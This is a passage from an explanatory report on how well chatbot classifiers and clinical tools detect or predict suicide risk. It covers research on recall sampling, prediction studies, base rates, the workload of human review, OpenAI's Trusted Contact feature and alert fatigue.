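Six out of six is a sensitivity of 100%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Ash had also offered crisis resources in all six. When a random sample contains no failures, the rule of three approximates the upper limit of the failure rate as 3 divided by the sample size. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%, which is half the share of conversations that contained a case (1%).

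In the example with 100,000 conversations, finding no missed cases in a sample of 600 unflagged ones would prove little. By the same rule, 920 missed cases would be very unlikely, but about 500 would still be possible, and recall could then be as low as 14%. To show that the classifier had missed no more than about 20 cases, clinicians would have to read roughly 15,000 unflagged conversations and find none that it had missed.

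Measuring a recall of 80% to within about 8 percentage points takes around 100 true cases. To find that many, clinicians would need to read 10,000 conversations at the base rate in the Ash sample, or review about 67,000 ChatGPT users at OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users. Researchers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from conversations with weak signs of risk and then weighting the results. But well-concealed cases are in the large group with no signs, where this approach saves the least reading.

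Random review also means strangers read intimate conversations by people who never raised an alarm. The Ash audit used only conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research, and people with something to hide may be less likely to agree. Stamatis and colleagues have withheld the transcripts to protect privacy, so outsiders cannot check the labels. They also caution that their result does not estimate recall for the whole population. Even in a much larger sample, clinicians could count only the cases they can recognise in the text.

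### Links to health and death records

Researchers could ask users for permission to link their chats to medical records or death registers, which would provide the later outcomes that most tests lack. The study of American veterans did something similar with clinicians' evaluations.

The samples would have to be very large. At the US rate of 13 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow about 770,000 users for a year to observe 100 deaths. Attempts are more common. If 0.9% of adults attempt suicide in a year, as in SAMHSA's survey, about 11,000 participants would be enough to observe 100 attempts, although medical records would show only those that led to treatment. Studying people recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals would require fewer participants, but the results might not apply to other users.

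Linked records mainly measure prediction. A user who hides suicidal thoughts and never attempts suicide would still look like someone the model was right not to flag. To measure detection, researchers could also give participants a confidential questionnaire about their current thoughts. The trial of Sona came close to this, but its users knew that a clinician might telephone. Ruling out such calls could encourage honesty, but researchers would then know that someone was in danger and have no plan to help.

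Consent is also difficult, because participants would have to agree in advance to let researchers use their records after they die, and they might write differently once they knew about the study. A file that combines chats with medical history can identify someone even without a name. Chats also contain private details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

### Accounts from people who survived an attempt

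People who have survived a suicide attempt could share their chats from the preceding weeks and explain what they were thinking and hiding. Their accounts could reveal concealed intent even where the chats contain no sign of it. The Kaiser Permanente interviews used a similar approach to study answers on a depression questionnaire.

The sample can be much smaller because every participant is known to have made an attempt. With 100 people who say they were hiding suicidal thoughts while using a chatbot, researchers could estimate the share a classifier flags to within about 10 percentage points. With 30, the margin could be as wide as 18 points. To calculate the false alarm rate, researchers would need a comparison group of users who were not suicidal.

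Survivors may remember their intentions differently after an attempt, and those willing to share their chats may have been more open from the start. Researchers would need to wait until participants were well enough to give meaningful consent, but memories fade and users may delete their chats in the meantime. A study of survivors would also leave out everyone who died. Families can sometimes provide a dead person's chats, but they may not know what the person was thinking when they wrote a message that looked ordinary.

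## How well clinicians, scales and algorithms have predicted suicide

Chatbot companies rarely learn what happens to their users, but psychiatrists have followed patients after risk assessments for more than 40 years. Their results are the best available guide to how well a correctly detected sign predicts later behaviour. A single sign is usually a weak predictor. For example, people who voice suicidal thoughts have roughly three times the odds of later suicide, but their probability of suicide is still low in most groups. Researchers have therefore tried to combine many signs, first with rating scales and later with algorithms.

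### Early attempts at prediction

The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny made the best-known early attempt to predict suicide in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983). He assessed 4,800 consecutive patients admitted to the psychiatric service of a veterans' hospital, using most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) gives the results after five years.

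| | Died by suicide | Did not die by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Rated lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

The high-risk group included 45% of the men who died by suicide and 16% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Pokorny considered missed cases inevitable, partly because some patients conceal their plans and partly because circumstances change. He was more concerned about false alarms, because 96.3% of the high-risk group did not die by suicide. He concluded that it was not feasible to identify the particular people who would die by suicide.

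Nielssen and colleagues compare this with a 2015 study of American soldiers, which applied machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) to detailed army records. The algorithm rated 5% of 53,769 psychiatric hospital stays as high risk, and just over half of the suicides in the following 12 months came after these stays. The likelihood ratio was therefore above 10, almost four times Pokorny's. But only 1.3% of the high-risk group died by suicide, compared with 3.7% in Pokorny's study. Suicide was about a tenth as common in the army study, partly because the follow-up was much shorter, and this lowered the percentage more than the better algorithm raised it.

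In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years, all of which had measured possible risk factors and later recorded suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Across 3,428 estimates, prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over time. However, few of the studies had tested several factors in combination, and the average study lasted nearly ten years, so the results provide little evidence about how well a combination of signs could predict these outcomes over the coming days. Franklin and colleagues recommended a shift to machine learning.

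### Clinicians' judgement and risk scales

Prediction studies often report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later has the outcome received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Clinicians' AUCs vary with the setting. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) covered 1,818 patients who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems. Among patients who were followed up, about 13% attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months. The clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 for attempts within six months.

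The Becker's Behavioral Health article *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* describes a 2025 study of suicide attempts in the 90 days after an assessment. Clinicians' risk ratings had an AUC of 0.77 for outpatients, 0.64 for inpatients and 0.60 in emergency departments. Models that used all 87 items the clinicians had recorded reached 0.87, 0.79 and 0.76, respectively. The models apparently made better use of the information the clinicians had collected.

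There is less evidence on how well clinicians predict deaths. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, cite an AUC of 0.57 for clinicians' judgement in the largest study to compare it with a structured assessment. The confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.73, so the clinicians' predictions could have been anywhere from worse than chance to moderately good.

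Risk scales also predict suicide poorly. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (2017), Greg Carter and colleagues pooled studies of these scales and found a positive predictive value of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. Much of the difference arises because self-harm is far more common than suicide. Matthew Large and colleagues pooled 40 years of research in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*. They found that about half of the suicides occurred in lower-risk groups, much as in Pokorny's study, and that risk assessment had not become more accurate over time.

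### Algorithms trained on health records

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether machine learning had done better. It pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, which can include self-injury without intent to die. It excluded studies that relied on self-reported behavior.

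Most of the 53 studies were cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. The others were case-control studies, in which researchers select people who had the outcome and compare them with people who did not.

| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
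| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

In the cohort studies, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or harmed themselves. The positive predictive values apply to groups with the average base rates in these studies, such as 0.7% a year for suicide. Spittal and colleagues also calculated how an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than any of the pooled results, would perform over one year in other groups.

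| Outcome and group | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

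In the general population, about 999 of every 1,000 flagged people would not die by suicide that year. Most flags are correct only in the group where the outcome is repeated self-harm.

Even those figures may be too favourable, because a clinician discharging a patient usually needs a forecast for the next days or weeks. Within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients self-harm, but only 2.1% do so within the first four weeks. At a base rate of 2.1%, even a likelihood ratio of 20 would give a positive predictive value of 30%.

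Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. By their assessment, the algorithms fully meet only one of 12 accepted principles for screening programmes. If a hospital reserved intensive treatment for people with high scores, most of those who later died by suicide would not receive it. Spittal and colleagues recommend that all patients treated in hospital for self-harm receive a needs assessment, help with risk factors that can change, and effective aftercare.

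The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had taken a similar position in 2022. It advises clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment. It recommends a psychosocial assessment instead, in which a mental health professional and the patient try to work out why the self-harm happened and what care would help. Lundahl points out that NICE still expects treatment plans to include a "risk formulation", which draws on many of the same factors as the older tools. This may partly explain why risk assessments remain common in the UK.

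NICE objects to prediction but does not rule out detecting current suicidal thoughts. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends screening all patients over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal thoughts.

### How study design can flatter a model

Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias. Case-control studies can be especially misleading because the researchers decide how many cases to include. If half the sample are cases, a model can have a high positive predictive value in the study and a very low one in a clinic.

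Two studies from 2025 illustrate the difference. Martinez-Romo and colleagues applied a language model to the clinical notes of 778 psychiatric patients in Spain, 18% of whom had received treatment for self-harm. The positive predictive value was 87%, but it would be about 40% with the same likelihood ratio (30.5) and a base rate of 2.1%, the average for self-harm in the cohort studies. In a cohort study of suicide within 180 days, Yang and colleagues tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on the health records of 126,800 psychiatric inpatients, all US veterans. The positive predictive value was only 1.6%.

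Case-control studies can also overstate sensitivity. For self-harm, pooled sensitivity was 82% in case-control studies but 46% in cohort studies. One reason may be that some of the case-control studies measured something easier than prediction. For example, a 2018 study by Fernandes and colleagues identified suicide attempts that clinicians had already recorded in psychiatric notes. That is a useful task for a language model, but it does not involve forecasting new attempts.

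One row in the review's table looks implausibly good. It lists a model for predicting suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, with 100% specificity, a likelihood ratio of 853.5 and a positive predictive value of 13.9%. The original study, *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023), reports the 13.9 as a rate per 100,000 visits, not as a percentage.

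That unit also seems to be wrong. The suicide rate across all visits was 19 per 100,000, and the rate in a high-risk group should be higher. The group contained about 5% of the visits but 39.2% of those followed by a suicide, which implies a rate of about 150 per 100,000, or 15 per 10,000. The 13.9 is therefore probably per 10,000 visits, or 0.14%, and the likelihood ratio is about 7 or 8. Correcting the error would slightly lower the pooled likelihood ratio for suicide, which would strengthen the review's conclusion.

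Coley and colleagues studied another way researchers overestimate accuracy. A model can learn chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new patients. After a common statistical correction for this problem, the model's estimated AUC was 0.88, but its actual AUC on 3.75 million later visits was only 0.81.

Measured accuracy also depends on which outcome is predicted. In *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, one method had a c-statistic (equivalent to the AUC) of 0.741 for suicide and self-harm combined, but 0.665 for suicide alone. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange, 2024) reports an average AUC of 0.81 across studies of suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. More than a third of the reviewed studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured the signs and the outcome at the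 same time, so their models detected something already present rather than predicting a later outcome.

### The case for estimating probabilities

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics judge these models by the wrong measures. They accept that the positive predictive value for a rare outcome like suicide will be low at any threshold, but they object to sorting patients into classes. A threshold of 1% separates patients with nearly identical risks of 0.9% and 1.1%, and groups patients with risks of 1.1% and 8% together. A probability preserves the size of these differences, and a clinician can weigh it against the benefits and burdens of a particular treatment. Doctors already use probabilities this way for heart disease.

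Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 2% of the patients assigned a 2% risk will have the outcome. The AUC instead measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that doubled everyone's true risk would still rank patients perfectly, but all its probabilities would be wrong. Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration.

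They also object to calling an AUC too low without considering the alternatives. The most promising models for hospital patients with Covid-19 had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79, similar to those of some suicide models. But death was much more common among those patients than suicide is after self-harm, so the same AUC would usually give the Covid-19 models a higher positive predictive value.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel's main example is the Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm (OxSATS), which Fazel helped to develop. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues built it from Swedish records of 37,523 people who had received care for self-harm and tested it on 15,649 others (*Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, 2023). The tool uses 11 factors, including age, sex, mental health, medication and earlier self-harm, to estimate the probability of suicide within six and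 12 months. Its c-index, a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for when deaths occurred, was 0.77.

Fazel and colleagues had planned to define higher risk as a probability of at least 5%, but most patients scored far below that, so they added lower cut-offs and preferred 1%. At 1%, sensitivity for suicide within 12 months was 82% and specificity was 54%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The tool would flag about 46% of the patients in the test group, and about 2% of those flagged died by suicide within a year. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge this low positive predictive value and warn that a high score should not lead to anything harmful and should not by itself determine whether a patient is admitted to hospital.

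Lagerberg and colleagues, including Fazel, later tested OxSATS on 16,130 people who had come to an English hospital after self-harm. The tool ranked patients fairly well, with a c-index of 0.73, but it overestimated risk, predicting about 186 suicides within a year when 106 occurred. The base rate of suicide was lower than in Sweden, and the English data lacked one of the 11 factors. Lagerberg and colleagues then adjusted the formula using the same patients, so the predicted and observed totals matched, as expected. The adjusted formula still needs to be tested on other patients.

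### Where the disagreement lies

Both camps accept that most people with a high score will not die by suicide, but they disagree about whether newer tools are more accurate than older ones. Spittal and colleagues consider machine learning about as accurate as traditional scales. Fazel and colleagues call OxSATS a considerable advance because, at the 1% cut-off, it missed 18% of the suicides within 12 months, while other models typically miss more than half.

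Much of that difference comes from the cut-off, because any model catches more cases when it flags more people. OxSATS flagged almost half of the patients, while many of the algorithms in Spittal and colleagues' review flagged only about 5%. Better evidence for OxSATS is its c-index of 0.77, compared with a pooled AUC of 0.69 for suicide in the cohort studies, but the studies covered different groups of patients. The review's 53 studies did not include OxSATS.

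Nobody has settled whether using a suicide risk tool improves patients' outcomes. In 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured the effect of introducing a suicide prediction model. They recommend running randomised trials and judging each tool by how it improves decisions, including what those decisions cost. Even an accurate prediction can prevent a suicide only if it leads to effective help that the person would not otherwise have received.

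Other disagreements are about how to use the same numbers. In Spittal and colleagues' review, one model from 2018 ranked 48% of suicides within 90 days in the top 5% of risk. A hospital with very few places in an intensive programme might find that useful. But only about 0.3% of the model's flags were followed by a suicide, and a hospital that treated only the top 5% would miss the other 52%.

Fazel and colleagues argue that most health systems cannot offer 8 to 12 sessions of individual therapy to everyone who self-harms, so they need a way to set priorities. Nielssen and colleagues reply that if a treatment is effective and harmless, it is hard to justify denying it to lower-risk patients, whose risk is still far above the general population's. Lundahl adds that it would be unethical to give people with severe mental disorders less care because they do not seem suicidal, since they could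 still benefit from it. The dispute is partly about whether predicted risk or present need should decide who gets scarce care, so better calibration would not resolve it.

### What carries over to chatbots

The problem of low base rates applies fully to chatbots. If a service had 10 million users and their suicide rate matched the 0.01% a year in Spittal and colleagues' calculation, 1,000 of them would die by suicide in a year. An algorithm with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 450 of those 1,000 people and about 500,000 others. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people flagged would die by suicide that year.

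Predictions of suicide would be more accurate if they were limited to users known to be suicidal, but most would still be wrong. In the United States, nearly 300 adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a year for every person who dies by it. Even if everyone who died had been among those adults, only 0.34% of the group would have died by suicide that year. A positive result on a further test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability to about 3%. Suicidal thoughts are therefore a poor basis for predicting death, though detecting them correctly can still be a good reason to offer help now.

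Models based on health records have an advantage over chatbots when people conceal their intent, because they depend much less on what the person chooses to reveal. OxSATS, for example, includes no question about whether the patient is suicidal. An earlier episode of self-harm remains in the records even if the patient denies suicidal thoughts today.

Conversations contain information that records lack. Fazel and colleagues left symptoms such as hopelessness out of OxSATS because these are hard to establish from past records, but a user may describe them to a chatbot while experiencing them. A conversation may also show a change over a few hours, which no hospital register would capture.

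Recent information does not automatically make predictions accurate. MSRC's *Short-Term Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* describes research in which shortening the follow-up period alone did not improve the prediction of suicide attempts. Common warning signs such as insomnia, agitation and hopelessness were individually only marginally better than chance. Machine learning models that combined signs did better. A language model might find useful combinations in a conversation, but researchers would need to test its predictions against later attempts or deaths.

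Such tests are much easier with health records than with chats. Yang and colleagues studied veterans whose medical records were linked to a national register of deaths, but chatbot companies generally have no such data. Accuracy on clinical notes is no substitute for testing on chats, because clinicians choose what to record and often ask questions that chatbot users are never asked.

Without outcome data, a company cannot check calibration. OxSATS needed adjustment when researchers moved it from Swedish to English hospital patients, and chatbot users differ from hospital patients far more than those two groups differ from each other. A company could train a model to estimate a user's risk of suicide this month, but if the estimate was 2%, the company could not tell whether the true figure was 0.02%.

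Spittal and colleagues suggest using AI instead to identify risk factors that can change, such as problems with relationships, drinking or access to means. Many of these are much more common than suicide. If 30% of the people in a group had a particular problem, a flag for it with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be correct about 81% of the time. A chatbot could also ask the user whether it had understood the problem correctly, which it can't do with a forecast of death.

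## False alarms, human review and alert fatigue

A chatbot company faces a less severe base-rate problem if it tries to detect users who are suicidal now rather than predict who will die by suicide, because suicidal planning is far more common than suicide. But planning is still rare enough among chatbot users that false alarms can easily outnumber true cases. The company must then either pay people to review the flags or act on flags that nobody has checked.

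### How common the signs are

OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The second figure is lower, even though it also includes hints and thoughts without a plan, because it is a share of all messages, and even a user in crisis presumably sends many messages about other things.

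The figure of 1.2 million people mentioned earlier is based on a report by Platformer, a technology newsletter, that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* still used the same data for its estimate of more than a million users a week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 0.15% of users truly show them, and that a company estimates this share by counting the users its classifier flags. At 80% sensitivity, the classifier correctly flags 0.12% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the estimate is 0.22%. If it wrongly flags 0.2%, the estimate is 0.32%, more than twice the true share, although specificity has fallen only from 99.9% to 99.8%. A company that knows its error rates can correct for them,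 but OpenAI does not give any with its estimates.

In a footnote on precision and recall, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 99% sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent are 15 times as common as that disease, but the same test would still produce almost seven false alarms for each true case.

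### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 150,000, are currently planning suicide or intend to act. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 120,000 of these users and miss 30,000. It would also flag 1% of the other 99.85 million, adding 998,500 false alarms.

Now suppose the company has an equally accurate classifier for predicting which users will die by suicide within the week. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, slightly below the US rate, about 10,000 users would die by suicide in a year, or about 192 in a week.

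| Target | Specificity | True cases | True flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present planning or intent | 99% | 150,000 | 120,000 | 998,500 | 10.7% |
| Present planning or intent | 99.9% | 150,000 | 120,000 | 99,850 | 54.6% |
| Death within the week | 99% | 192 | 154 | 1,000,000 | 0.015% |
| Death within the week | 99.9% | 192 | 154 | 100,000 | 0.15% |

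At a specificity of 99.9%, more than half of the flags for present planning are correct, but only about one in 650 flags for death within the week is. If specificity falls to 99%, only about one in 6,500 flags for death within the week is correct. Even these figures are optimistic, since the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed identified about 45% of later suicides at a specificity of 95%.

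These figures are per user, but many classifiers scan one message at a time. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag, so weekly specificity per user is about 95%. To keep it at 99%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000. In practice, errors probably cluster among people who often write about death, such as crime novelists. Fewer users would then get a false flag, but some would get them repeatedly.

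### Lowering the cut-off

Classifiers usually produce a score, and the company chooses the cut-off above which a score triggers a flag. A lower cut-off catches more people who conceal suicidal intent, but it also flags more people who have no such intent.

OpenAI's estimate counts only explicit signs. Since about half of suicidal people tell nobody, suppose that another 150,000 of the 100 million users are planning suicide but write guardedly. As before, the classifier catches 80% of the users who write openly, at a specificity of 99%. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and that guarded users score on average 0.8 standard deviations higher than users who are not suicidal.

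| Specificity | Open cases flagged | Guarded cases flagged | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 120,000 | 9,500 | 170,500 | 1.0 million | 11.5% |
| 95% | 140,400 | 29,900 | 129,700 | 5.0 million | 3.3% |
| 79% | 148,700 | 75,000 | 76,300 | 21.1 million | 1.0% |

Lowering specificity from 99% to 95% lets the system detect about 41,000 more suicidal users but adds 4 million false alarms, or roughly 98 for each additional case. Lowering it again to 79% detects another 53,000, with about 300 false alarms for each. The company has to flag more than a fifth of all users to detect half of the guarded ones.

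The positive predictive values in the table overstate how well the lower cut-offs perform, because they also count the easy cases that the strictest cut-off already finds. Of the extra flags added by moving to the lowest cut-off, only about one in 300 is correct.

### The work of reviewing flags

In the original example, the classifier flags 1,118,500 users a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 93,200 hours, which is full-time work for 2,330 reviewers before allowing for breaks, training or second opinions. Raising specificity to 99.9% reduces the number of reviewers needed to about 460. Lowering the cut-off to catch more guarded users, as in the second row of the table above, raises it to about 10,700. A service with 800 million weekly users would need eight times as many reviewers in each case.

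A reviewer may need only five minutes to assess an explicit statement, but may need to read weeks of conversations to judge whether a story is really about its author.

Having too few reviewers also causes delays. In the example, about 6,660 flags arrive every hour. If the team can review only 90% of them, the backlog grows to about 112,000 in a week, and a new flag then waits almost 19 hours if flags are reviewed in order of arrival. If the company reviewed the highest scores first, the clearest cases would be seen quickly, but guarded users tend to have lower scores and would wait longest.

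The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* suggests that delays in human review are a problem. It describes a tiny team that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI has gradually extended human review to users who may harm themselves. Its *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm other people. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025 added a similar check for teenagers. According to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025), a specialised team reviews possible signs of self-harm, and if it finds acute distress, OpenAI contacts parents who have not opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes raise false alarms but said it preferred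 to alert parents.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version for adults in May. In the settings, the user invites one adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept within a week. OpenAI's automated systems then check for talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If they flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to approach that person directly.

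A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short email, text or in-app message. OpenAI gives only the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, without sharing any of the conversation.

According to its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI sends a flagged conversation for human review only after the user has received a notice. If the classifier performed as in the worked example, about nine in ten notices would go to people who were not planning suicide, even if reviewers later stopped every mistaken message to a contact. The notice also shows guarded users what kind of remark leads to a review, which may make some of them more careful about what they write.

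Because the feature is optional, it creates much less work than reviewing every user would. If 1% of 800 million weekly users enrolled, the classifier in the example would flag about 89,500 of them a week, enough to occupy 186 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either few people have enrolled or its classifier flags far fewer than 1% of harmless users. A spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

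Many users may not know Trusted Contact exists. NPR's reporter uses ChatGPT but had never been told about the feature, and the app did not mention it when a colleague opened a new account. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI says the feature does not yet work in voice conversations.

People who enrol are probably more open than average. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups earlier in 2026 with members of peer support groups who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants wanted to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up. Many people seriously considering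 suicide believe they are a burden on others, so they may also hesitate to name anyone.

Little is publicly known about how well the alerts for parents work. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists several unknowns, including how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one when it should. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures. Parents may get no alert because the classifier never flagged the conversation, a reviewer dismissed it or the message did not get through, and each cause needs a different remedy.

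### What a second check can add

Suppose the reviewers in the worked example confirm 90% of the true cases they see and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. They would confirm 108,000 true cases and wrongly confirm about 49,900 false alarms out of the 1,118,500 flags. Precision would rise from 10.7% to 68%.

Human review can lower sensitivity but cannot raise it. The classifier catches 80% of true cases and the reviewers confirm 90% of those, so overall sensitivity is 72%. Perfect reviewers would raise precision to 100%, but sensitivity would still be 80% because they would never see the 30,000 suicidal users whom the classifier missed. To find those users, a company has to change the classifier or add another way for cases to reach a reviewer, such as reports from friends.

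The calculation also assumes that reviewers and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely because both read the same text. Suppose that 10% of the false alarms look exactly like true cases, as a convincing first-person story might, and that reviewers confirm 90% of these lookalikes. Precision then reaches only about 44%.

A second check is more useful if it brings in new information. In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022) found that face-to-face screening combined with a risk model outperformed either alone. The model, studied at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, uses diagnoses, medication, earlier visits and other health records. Such a model may flag a patient who denies suicidal thoughts in the interview, but this helps only if the hospital acts when either test is positive. Requiring both to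 be positive reduces false alarms but misses patients who deny their thoughts.

### Alerts that clinicians do not act on

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts when most of them prove unfounded. Hospitals have long dealt with it because their computer systems warn doctors about possible problems with prescriptions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

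Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians treating outpatients had overridden about 53% of roughly 157,000 medication alerts, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. Ancker's team found no sign that clinicians gradually lost interest in a new alert, so repetition may matter more than the passage of time.

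The most direct evidence about suicide alerts comes from a randomised trial at Vanderbilt, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025). It tested two kinds of alert in neurology clinics that did not routinely screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the system randomly assigned the visit to either a pop-up alert that interrupted the clinician or a passive notice in the patient's summary. Of 7,732 visits, 596 (8%) met this threshold.

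| | Pop-up alert | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly worked better. The passive notice seems to have had little effect, since clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, when there was no alert. But with the pop-up, clinicians still decided against an assessment, or did not respond, in 58% of visits. In almost half of the visits where they decided to assess the patient, the notes contain no record of an assessment.

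Alert fatigue from these pop-ups is an unlikely explanation, because the trial's 71 clinicians each saw only about four on average over six months. Other alerts in the same system may have caused fatigue, but Walsh and colleagues did not measure it.

The clinicians may also have been right to doubt the alerts. The model's average predicted risk for the 561 patients was about 3.3%, which implies roughly 19 suicide attempts within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded attempts or episodes of suicidal ideation in that period. The hospital's records could have missed attempts treated at other hospitals or never treated, but the gap is large enough that the model probably overestimated risk in these clinics. The assessments are unlikely to explain the gap, because clinicians assessed very few patients in the passive group.

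People who review chatbot flags would see far more alerts than these clinicians did. At five minutes each, a reviewer in the worked example reads 96 flags in an eight-hour day, of which about 10 are true cases. With a lower cut-off, about three of the 96 are. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Reading conversations is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

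Alert fatigue could cancel the benefit of a lower cut-off. In the example with guarded users, the classifier passes 129,500 true cases to reviewers at a specificity of 99% and 170,300 at 95%. If reviewers confirm 90% of true cases at the stricter cut-off, they find about 116,600. At the lower cut-off, the company would hire more than four times as many reviewers, but they would find fewer true cases if their sensitivity fell below about 68%.

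### False alarms in school monitoring

American schools have used similar systems for years. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that the companies do not disclose their false alarm rates, so the public depends on districts that keep their own records.

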